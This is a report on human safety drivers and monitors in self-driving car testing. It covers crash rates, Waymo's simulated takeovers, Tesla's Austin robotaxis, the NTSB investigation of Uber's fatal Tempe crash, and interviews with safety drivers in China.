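The test car also drove into an object, a parked vehicle, a pedestrian or an animal 21 times with the software driving and 10 times after a takeover. In total, it hit something in 49 of these crashes, the ones that the safety driver failed to prevent or may have caused.

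California alone recorded 9.7 million supervised test miles in two of the four years, with 5.8 million reported in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and 3.9 million the following year. The 49 crashes therefore happened less than once per 200,000 supervised miles on average, and perhaps much less often. This rough estimate leaves out head-on and junction crashes, for which Wiacek doesn't give the same breakdown, and it depends on companies reporting honestly. Established fleets probably drove most of the miles, so it would be rash to apply the rate to a new network that needs an intervention every few miles.

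### Takeovers that end in a crash

While the software was driving, the test car struck the other vehicle in 2 of the 205 crashes in the table. After an intentional takeover, it did so in 16 of 53.

This doesn't prove that safety drivers are worse than the software. They take over when something is going wrong, so many of the 53 crashes may have been unavoidable by then, and successful takeovers never appear in the crash data. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes one report in which the operator took over and reversed away from a car backing towards them, but the other car kept coming and hit the front of the test car. The takeover did no harm there, but in other cases a driver who suddenly has to steer may not have checked the next lane.

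In October 2018, a car began to move into the lane of a Waymo test vehicle in Mountain View, California. The safety driver took over, steered to the right and hit a motorcycle coming up from behind, injuring the rider. Waymo said afterwards that, according to its simulation, the software would have avoided the collision if the driver had left it in control.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, because the software monitors all sides of the car at once, which a person can't do. But the company was judging its own software with its own simulator, and the result favoured it. Whether or not Waymo was right, safety drivers should practise braking in their lane by default, and swerve only if they already know that the next lane is clear.

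### Waymo's simulated collisions

Schwall and colleagues applied the same kind of simulation to a whole fleet. They wanted to know what Waymo's cars would have done in 2019 if the operators had never taken over. The cars were Chrysler Pacificas on Phoenix-area roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the paper also covers 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. For each takeover, Waymo's engineers worked as follows:

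1. They loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover into a simulator and ran the software version that had been in the car that day.
2. They checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Without this step, a following driver who had no need to slow down in reality would crash into a simulated car that had stopped.
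4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car had hit.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Another 27 did, and the cars also had 20 real contacts, which makes 47 in total. In two of the real ones the operator had taken over but couldn't avoid the contact, and the simulation showed that it would have been worse without the takeover. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, so its published split is 18 real and 29 simulated:

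| Estimated severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Light injury possible, no airbag opens | 1 | 8 |
| Light injury possible, an airbag opens | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |

One of the real contacts, a rear-end crash in which the other vehicle's airbag opened, happened during driverless operation. Excluding that crash, the cars had one contact per 320,000 miles with operators aboard, compared with an estimated one per 130,000 without them.

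That comparison understates what the operators did, because 14 of the 18 real contacts were rear-end crashes in which somebody else hit the Waymo car. Among the other 33 contacts, real and simulated, the operators prevented 27 and made two less severe. Two of those 29 takeovers (7 per cent) therefore still ended in a contact, although with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 23 per cent.

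These results are better than one would expect from the research on complacency. The operators needed to prevent or soften a contact only once every 210,000 miles. At 100 miles per shift, one person would face this about once in ten working years, yet the operators as a group avoided nearly all of these contacts. Waymo selected people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness, which may well have helped.

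However, the dangers were probably easy to notice, because another road user had made a mistake or broken a rule in nearly all 47 events. In one, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle at night on the wrong side of the road. In four others, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn. A learned driver that fails to brake for an ordinary queue of traffic gives far less warning, so Waymo's record is weak evidence that safety drivers would catch that kind of failure equally well.

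The simulated contacts are also estimates. Waymo's model gave each road user a single response, whereas a real driver might have been looking at a phone or reacted unusually fast. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions would not have happened and that some events simulated as harmless would have ended in a crash. They also say that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate the rate of severe crashes. Seeing no severe crashes in that distance rules out only rates above about one per 2 million miles.

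The method is still the best way to learn what safety drivers contribute, and other developers could use it. Schwall and colleagues don't say how much of Waymo's 2019 software was learned, so their contact rates aren't a reliable basis for predicting how a new network will perform.

### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

Tesla describes its driving software as an end-to-end neural network, so its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, provides one of the few public crash records for learned driving software under human supervision. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

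Press accounts differ on where the monitors sat in Tesla's robotaxis. TechSpot reported that they sat in the front passenger seat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that they were behind the wheel in two crashes, one in July 2025 and one in January 2026. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, described a monitor with a finger on a kill switch.

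A monitor in the passenger seat with a stop switch can deal with a car that fails to brake, if the switch brakes hard enough, but has no pedals and can't steer properly. This gives less protection than a safety driver does, so the risk estimates for conventional test fleets don't apply to cars monitored this way.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, slowly at first. In March, Electrek (2026) counted about 35 cars with a monitor and only one without.

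Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the accounts up to March. All 17 cars had a monitor aboard. In eight of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, which was usually stationary. A dog ran into one car, and a different car hit a kerb after a puncture.

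Five more cars hit something stationary while the software was driving: a chain across a car park entrance, the hitch of a parked trailer, an electricity pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. These are the clearest failures of supervision in the record. Nobody was hurt, and the speeds ranged from 1 to 18 mph. The car that hit the tow truck scraped its own left mirror, and a safety monitor in the right-hand seat would have had a poor view of the gap on that side.

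The remaining two crashes happened after a remote operator took control. In July 2025 a car stopped and did not continue, so the monitor asked for help, and the operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, emphasises that most of the 17 incidents were minor, which is fair. But a remote driver who hits a fence could also hit a pedestrian, and in both cases the monitor in the car did not prevent the collision.

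Electrek (2026) reported in July that a similar crash had followed in Houston. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, there had been five such crashes by the end of September. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them up to September 2026. The unmonitored cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about 80,000 miles per crash, compared with roughly 57,000 for the monitored cars up to January. Tesla changed its software and service areas in the meantime and probably removed monitors first where it expected the fewest problems, so the difference doesn't show that the monitors did no good.

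In July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Motorhead's count includes three driverless crashes a month from May to July. These statements could both be true, depending on what Tesla considers notable.

### Comparing Tesla's crash rate with human drivers'

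By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with two figures for human drivers, and Electrek used a third that tries to include crashes nobody reports to the police:

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to the police | 500,000 | 9 times |
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's own safety report | 229,000 | 4 times |
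| Estimate including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

The police-reported figure is the wrong one to use because hardly anyone calls the police after scraping a kerb at 2 mph, while Tesla has to report it to NHTSA. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that drivers don't report 60 per cent of crashes that damage only property. Including those crashes lowers the figure from 500,000 miles per crash to roughly 200,000, which still excludes contacts that cause no damage.

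If only five of the 14 crashes were of a kind that human drivers normally report, Tesla's rate would be one per 160,000 miles, about three times the police-reported human rate. But with so few crashes, the true average distance between them could plausibly be anywhere from 70,000 to almost 500,000 miles. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the monitored cars crashed more often than human drivers would have.

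Road type adds more uncertainty. National averages include long motorway journeys, which have few crashes per mile, while Tesla's cars drove in a city. Austin may also be unusually difficult. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes it as an exception to Waymo's good results elsewhere.

Serious crashes would allow a more reliable comparison, because people report nearly all of them, but a small fleet has too few. Tesla's monitored cars had two injury crashes in those 800,000 miles. At Templeton's rough rate of one per 2 million miles, human drivers would average 0.4 over that distance, and would have two or more by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo, with 127 million driverless miles, claims 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But the transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Fortune (2026), says nobody yet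 knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

Electrek argues that the comparison makes Tesla's software look safer than it is, because the monitors must have prevented some crashes that the software alone would have had. This is right about the software, but while the monitors were aboard, the combined crash rate of software and monitor measured the risk to people on the streets of Austin. An estimate of how many crashes the monitors prevented would show how much of that safety depended on them. Waymo published such an estimate for 2019, but Tesla has not released one for Austin.

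## Accident investigations

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car recorded enough data for investigators to reconstruct the six seconds before the crash in detail. Unlike crash totals, investigations like this show how several protections can fail together. They don't show how often such failures occur, because nobody investigates when a safety driver looks away and the road is empty.

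### Six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. The road was dry and had street lights, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

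| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects her; classed as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
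| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; collision imminent; holds back braking | Looking down |
| 1.0 | 43 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off because the driver has steered | Steers left |

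The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alarm because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

The safety driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input in the 19 minutes before it.

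### How the software lost track of her

Uber's software first classified each object, then assigned it a likely goal, and then predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Because the woman's classification kept changing, the software did not detect for more than four seconds that she was walking across the road.

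The software also did not assign the goal of "crossing the road" to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict such a path only for someone it had tracked continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to watch for people crossing in the wrong place, and the drivers said they routinely encountered such people. Uber had therefore recognised the danger but relied on the safety driver to deal with it.

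Uber's software was of the older kind, divided into separate stages. A learned driver that turns camera images directly into a path need not classify objects, so it may be incapable of this particular mistake, but it can still drive towards a person without slowing down. Investigators would find that failure harder to explain, because Uber's software left a readable list of classifications, whereas a learned driver might leave only images and a series of paths. The rest of the case applies almost unchanged to a learned driver, because it concerns the protections that remained after the software failed.

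### Uber's limits on emergency braking

Uber had restricted what its software could do in an emergency. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then followed a fixed procedure:

1. It held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The safety driver got no alert.
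2. During that second, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver had a chance to take over.
3. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, it braked as hard as they allowed.
4. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It never braked hard merely to soften an impact.

Once a crash had become unavoidable, the car barely braked. Uber limited the braking because immature software raises many false alarms, and it didn't want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response to them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable, but found that braking so little when a crash was unavoidable made the testing more dangerous.

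Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved little. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph, because the braking force would have been building up for most of that distance. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The brakes could slow the car at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would just have stopped it in time if they had reached full force instantly, but real brakes take time to respond.

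These estimates assume that the woman stayed in the car's path. She was walking, so even moderate braking might have given her time to get clear.

### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software took control.

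Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's systems. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. No federal standard required the car to have Volvo's systems, so switching them off did not violate any federal standard.

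Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the safety driver had done nothing, the car would have slowed enough for the woman to walk out of its path in 17 variations, and would have hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model at the same speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

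A warning 2.5 seconds before impact might have been enough by itself, since the safety driver would have had about 1.3 seconds to start braking fully and still stop in time. That is tight for someone looking at a phone, but she had no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The safety driver watched the road, while a colleague in the passenger seat monitored the software on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver and installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. Uber said this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more cars.

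Uber had a case for removing the second person, since the tablet needed only one or two touches while the car was moving. But the safety driver now had to look away from the road to make a note, which had been the colleague's job. NTSB also thought the second person reminded the driver of their job. Losing that reminder probably mattered more in Tempe than losing the help with notes, because it would have been much harder to watch television next to a colleague.

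Uber could also have found out about the phone from the camera pointing at the driver in each car. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Finding so many through occasional checks suggests that there were others, and Uber should then have checked every driver.

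The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a recording of this safety driver before the crash. She had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether a driver is watching the road.

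### What an attentive driver could have done

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit the woman. She had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. The NTSB starts its estimate at that point because people rarely look far outside their own lane while steering through a bend. It calculates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time.

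This is cautious. NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground, so a calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds:

| Time from leaving the bend to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 s: slow end of the usual range for a surprised driver | Stops 22 metres short |
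| 2.4 s: average of the pooled takeover studies without a warning | Stops 4 metres short |
| 2.9 s: the same, after waiting half a second for the software to brake | Hits her at about 24 mph |

Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, so a driver who did this could have reacted faster than these times. The last row is still realistic for an attentive driver, because Uber's software normally braked for obstacles by itself and gave no signal that it was withholding braking.

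The estimate also depends on how early a driver could see her. In the video from the car, she appears only about two seconds before impact, which would have left roughly 0.8 seconds to start braking. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car saw a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. This shows that the woman was visible, but other drivers might not have noticed her at once, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which seems right.

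### Four protections that depended on one person

The four protections that failed in Tempe were not independent. If they had been, and each failed one time in ten, all four would have failed together only once in 10,000 times. Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, held back its own system's braking, removed the second person from the car and left the recordings unwatched. Each of these was easier to justify if the safety driver was paying attention, and none of the four protections could compensate when she wasn't.

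The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The driver deliberately broke the rules by watching television, but the NTSB also described such long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. A company that employs hundreds of safety drivers therefore has to expect that some will stop paying attention.

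Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents under software control in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test cars struck something only twice: a bent bollard, and a parked car after a safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. Uber's fleet had also driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or around 560,000 miles. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above about one per 190,000 miles.

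### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed nearly every protection:

| | March 2018 | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while the software drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Immediate, even if only to soften a crash |
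| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the safety driver | Recordings, rarely watched | Camera sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Time in the driving seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

To keep the Volvo's systems on, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority when both tried to brake. The technical conflict had been real, but the companies solved it within nine months. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, although it was then testing only at low speed.

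The new software kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software recognised the woman at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers learn little about the next fault from repairing a known one, so the changes that didn't depend on the software were more valuable. The simplest was the lower speed limit. A car needs only about a third as much distance to brake from 25 mph as from 45 mph.

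The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application explaining how the developer would deal with inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state vehicle regulators to urge other states to do the same.

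### TuSimple's outdated steering command

In Tempe, the software did not brake, and the safety driver failed to brake in its place. Four years later, a TuSimple truck crashed even though its safety driver responded quickly to a steering command that should never have reached the wheels.

On 6 April 2022, the truck was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. When they tried to engage the software, the truck swerved left across another lane and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. The Drive describes video from the cab in which the steering wheel jerks left and the driver frantically turns it back, while the truck narrowly misses a pickup.

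The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) describes an internal TuSimple report on the cause of the accident. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly restarted the system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, enough time to travel 2.7 miles at 65 mph.

TuSimple's report to NHTSA, reproduced in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), says that a control unit turned the steering before anybody had initialised it, and doesn't mention an old command. The two accounts are compatible, since a unit that has not restarted properly could still hold an old command, but no public investigation has confirmed that this happened. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the federal truck safety agency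 closed its investigation without a penalty and that, according to TuSimple, NHTSA declined to open one.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. The system should not have engaged when it wasn't working properly, and it should have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old and blocked such a sharp turn at 65 mph. A control interface can make these three simple checks without a camera.

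The check on sharp turns is the weakest of the three on its own. A vehicle that stays within the UN limits for lane-keeping systems can still move sideways by a 3.6-metre lane in about 1.8 seconds. But this driver started correcting almost immediately, so about one more second could have kept the truck off the barrier.

TuSimple first blamed human error. Its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, called the crash "an incident with a correctable flaw", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. The company later accepted that both its computer system and the safety driver were responsible. It grounded its fleet and changed the system so that nobody could engage it until it was fully working.

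The change was necessary, but *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* calls it a "technical band-aid" for one kind of failure, and asks whether the crew had a two-person checklist and, if so, why they didn't follow it. People eventually skip a step in any procedure they repeat several times a day, so a system in which a skipped restart can turn the wheel at motorway speed has a design problem, whatever the crew did.

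The Wall Street Journal also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the software off and that managers had dismissed safety drivers' concerns about it. TuSimple replied that it actively asks for and reviews its employees' concerns. Nobody has shown that this fault played a part in the crash. If it existed, it would be more serious than the outdated command, because an attentive safety driver is of little use if the override doesn't work.

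TuSimple said this was the first road crash it was responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). Even if that is right, one crash in 7.2 million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 1.5 million miles. TuSimple reported the crash to NHTSA but said it didn't think it had to, because the driving software had not been operating in the previous 30 seconds. If other companies read the rule the same way and did not report such crashes, the national figures would leave out crashes in which the interface fails just as somebody engages the software.

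### A takeover that caused a crash in Singapore

On 17 January 2026, a self-driving shuttle on a road test in Punggol, Singapore, hit a road divider after its safety officer took over. It had no passengers and nobody was hurt. The Land Transport Authority (LTA, 2026) reviewed the crash with the operator, ComfortDelGro. They concluded that the shuttle had detected an object that was not on the road and had correctly moved into the next lane as a precaution. The officer saw it changing lanes for no obvious reason and intervened. In their simulation, the shuttle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely if the officer had not intervened.

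ComfortDelGro helped to carry out the review, so it was not independent, and a simulation that clears the software should be treated with the same caution as Waymo's after the motorcycle crash in California. The operator's first account, reported by Mothership (2026), differed slightly from the review because it placed the small object on the road. The software was not at fault in either account. The officer's decision is easy to understand, because the lane change made sense only to someone who knew what the shuttle had detected. A display of detected objects might have helped.

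Testing resumed on 30 January. In the Ministry of Transport's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting transport minister said the crash showed why safety officers need time to get used to how the vehicles behave. That is true, but an officer who has learned to accept unexplained lane changes will probably be slower to stop a mistaken one. If officers practise braking in their lane by default, an unnecessary intervention will at least do little harm.

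### Sixteen Avride crashes in Texas

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that carries passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) reports 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas, which damaged property and caused one minor injury. Avride says that a trained safety operator was supervising the car in each crash, that most of the cars were moving slowly, and that other road users triggered many of the crashes.

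NHTSA has not published a finding, but it has described the footage. The cars moved into lanes other drivers were using, failed to stop for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the road, according to Quartz (2026). The agency said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" (*US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

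Live in the Future's *Uber’s Robotaxi Partner Crashed 16 Times in Four Months* reports that, according to NHTSA, the safety operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. The list leaves out every failure that the operators corrected in time, so it can't show how often they prevented a crash. If they prevented 150 other crashes in the same period, they caught about nine in ten of the dangerous situations, but if they prevented none, they provided hardly any protection. Avride's records of interventions would help to establish how many crashes they prevented, and video from inside the 16 cars would show whether the operators were watching the road.

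## Safety drivers' own accounts of the work

Safety drivers can explain things that crash reports leave out, such as how long their managers want them to wait before taking over. Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). The drivers came from eight companies testing Level 3 and Level 4 cars, and had done the job for six months to five and a half years. Nine had since left, which may have made it easier for them to criticise their employers.

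The researchers found participants through professional groups, social media and personal contacts. Interviews with a sample like this can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, because volunteers may be unusually unhappy or keen, and friends often work for the same company.

### Learning what the car will do

Most of the 26 safety drivers had driven for a living before, including 16 on ride-hailing or similar platforms and eight in taxis. They said companies wanted experience, quick reactions and good driving habits, and preferred younger applicants. Chu and colleagues found no solid evidence that younger people supervise better. Training took from a few weeks to several months, and one driver said about half of their group failed the exams.

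Many drivers said their classroom training helped little in an emergency. One company had warned its drivers that the radar often misses low objects, but one driver found the warning hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared. After one fright, the driver remembered it. These accounts fit Victor's experiment, in which a class did little to prevent crashes. Another driver needed about a year to get to know the car. These drivers were learning from frightening moments on public roads, and a company could have staged many of those moments on a track.

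Companies also asked drivers to keep judging the traffic and deciding what they would do while the software drove. This helps because a driver who has already decided to brake is more likely to notice that the car isn't braking.

### Staying alert

Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Few said their attention faded over time, and some said it grew, although long concentration left them tired. This seems to contradict the experiments on vigilance, but the conditions were different. These drivers worked on busy city streets with software that often surprised them, usually for no more than an hour at a time, which is far less than general drivers' hours rules allow.

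The drivers' answers are still weak evidence about attention. Drivers may not notice when their minds wander, and telling a researcher about it means admitting negligence, a problem Chu and colleagues acknowledge. The Tempe operator's account of what she had been looking at also conflicted with the tablet's records.

Other road users add to the work. The software was often so cautious that it slowed or stopped unexpectedly, so drivers watched their mirrors for vehicles about to hit them from behind. The American crash reports support this worry, but a driver checking a mirror can't see a pedestrian ahead. Some people deliberately stopped in front of the test cars to see how they would react. One driver said taxi drivers used to bully the cars after news reports that the technology would take their jobs.

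Drivers may not stay as alert in a car that hardly ever makes a mistake. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the city was considering an ordinance that would put paid human "safety monitors" in self-driving cars. Waymo already runs cars elsewhere with no one at the wheel, so its monitors would have much less to correct than the Chinese drivers did.

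### Waiting for the mistake

Companies gave their safety drivers opposite instructions about when to take over. One driver's employer wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because a driver who steps in at the first sign of trouble never finds out what the car would have done. Another driver's manager insisted that drivers take over promptly and not test the car's limits. A third driver sometimes let odd behaviour continue on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing this was wrong.

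The first employer had a reason for wanting drivers to wait before intervening. If a car approaches a stationary queue at 30 mph and the safety driver brakes 30 metres away, the engineers don't know whether the software would have braked at 28 metres or not at all. A driver who waits until the car is 15 metres away learns that the software didn't brake at 28 metres, but has only half the distance left to stop.

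According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, Tesla drivers in a group called the Rodeo Team deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened only at the last possible moment, to produce training data. Business Insider first reported the group's existence in 2024. Tesla had not commented publicly on the lawsuit that brought the group back into the news.

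At 30 mph on dry tarmac, a driver must start braking about 11 metres before a queue of traffic to avoid hitting it. A driver who brakes a fifth of a second later will hit it at about 15 mph. People's response times vary by more than that, so even a skilled driver who aims to brake at the last moment will sometimes brake too late. On a public road, the collision may involve someone who never agreed to take part in the test.

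The Chinese drivers said that in a real emergency they ignored company policy and followed their instincts. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software might be right. Chu and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies in which people under time pressure tended to accept the automation's suggestion. It is safer for a safety driver to trust the software too little than too much, although distrust can cause unnecessary takeovers like the one in Punggol. Distrust also doesn't make up for an instruction to wait, because by the time the driver feels in danger, much of the room to stop may be gone.

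### Taking over early and simulating the rest

A developer can get most of the information without the late takeover. A test plan could work as follows:

1. Before the drive, the company fixes a takeover point for each common situation. For a queue at 30 mph, the driver acts if the car is 30 metres away and hasn't started to slow.
2. The company never counts an unnecessary takeover against the driver.
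3. Engineers run the same software version from the recording to find out what it would have done, as Waymo did for its Phoenix fleet.
4. If the answer is unclear, they stage the situation on a closed track with a soft dummy and let the software continue to the end.

In the queue example, a driver who takes one second to start braking has 16.6 metres left in which to stop. That requires braking at 5.4 m/s², which is firm but well short of the car's limit.

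The engineers then need to simulate very little. If the software had kept the car at 30 mph for another 0.4 seconds, the car could no longer have stopped in time, even braking at 8 m/s². In those 0.4 seconds, the simulated car gets less than half a metre ahead of the real one, so the simulator hardly has to alter the recorded camera images. The engineers would need a longer simulation to find out how hard the car would have hit the queue, but that matters less than whether the software would have braked in time.

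The method works less well when other people would have reacted to the car. If the software was about to squeeze past a cyclist, the simulator also has to model the cyclist's reaction realistically, and getting that reaction wrong could hide a dangerous mistake. In such cases, engineers should assume the worse outcome or test the situation on a track.

Late takeovers may not be the best training data, since ending each attempt early worked better in Wayve's 2018 simulations. Late takeovers also give the network examples of emergency stops instead of gentle braking.

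### New software, old expectations

A safety driver learns how particular software behaves, and an update can suddenly change that behavior. The Chinese drivers said that engineers told them only roughly what had changed in a new version and didn't know when it might fail. One driver described an update with many strange problems that the engineers couldn't explain. Another almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer working remotely had said was fixed.

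Managers can't follow SAE's guidance on explaining updates if they don't know what changed. This is likely to be a bigger problem with learned driving software, because engineers have no list of changed rules to give them.

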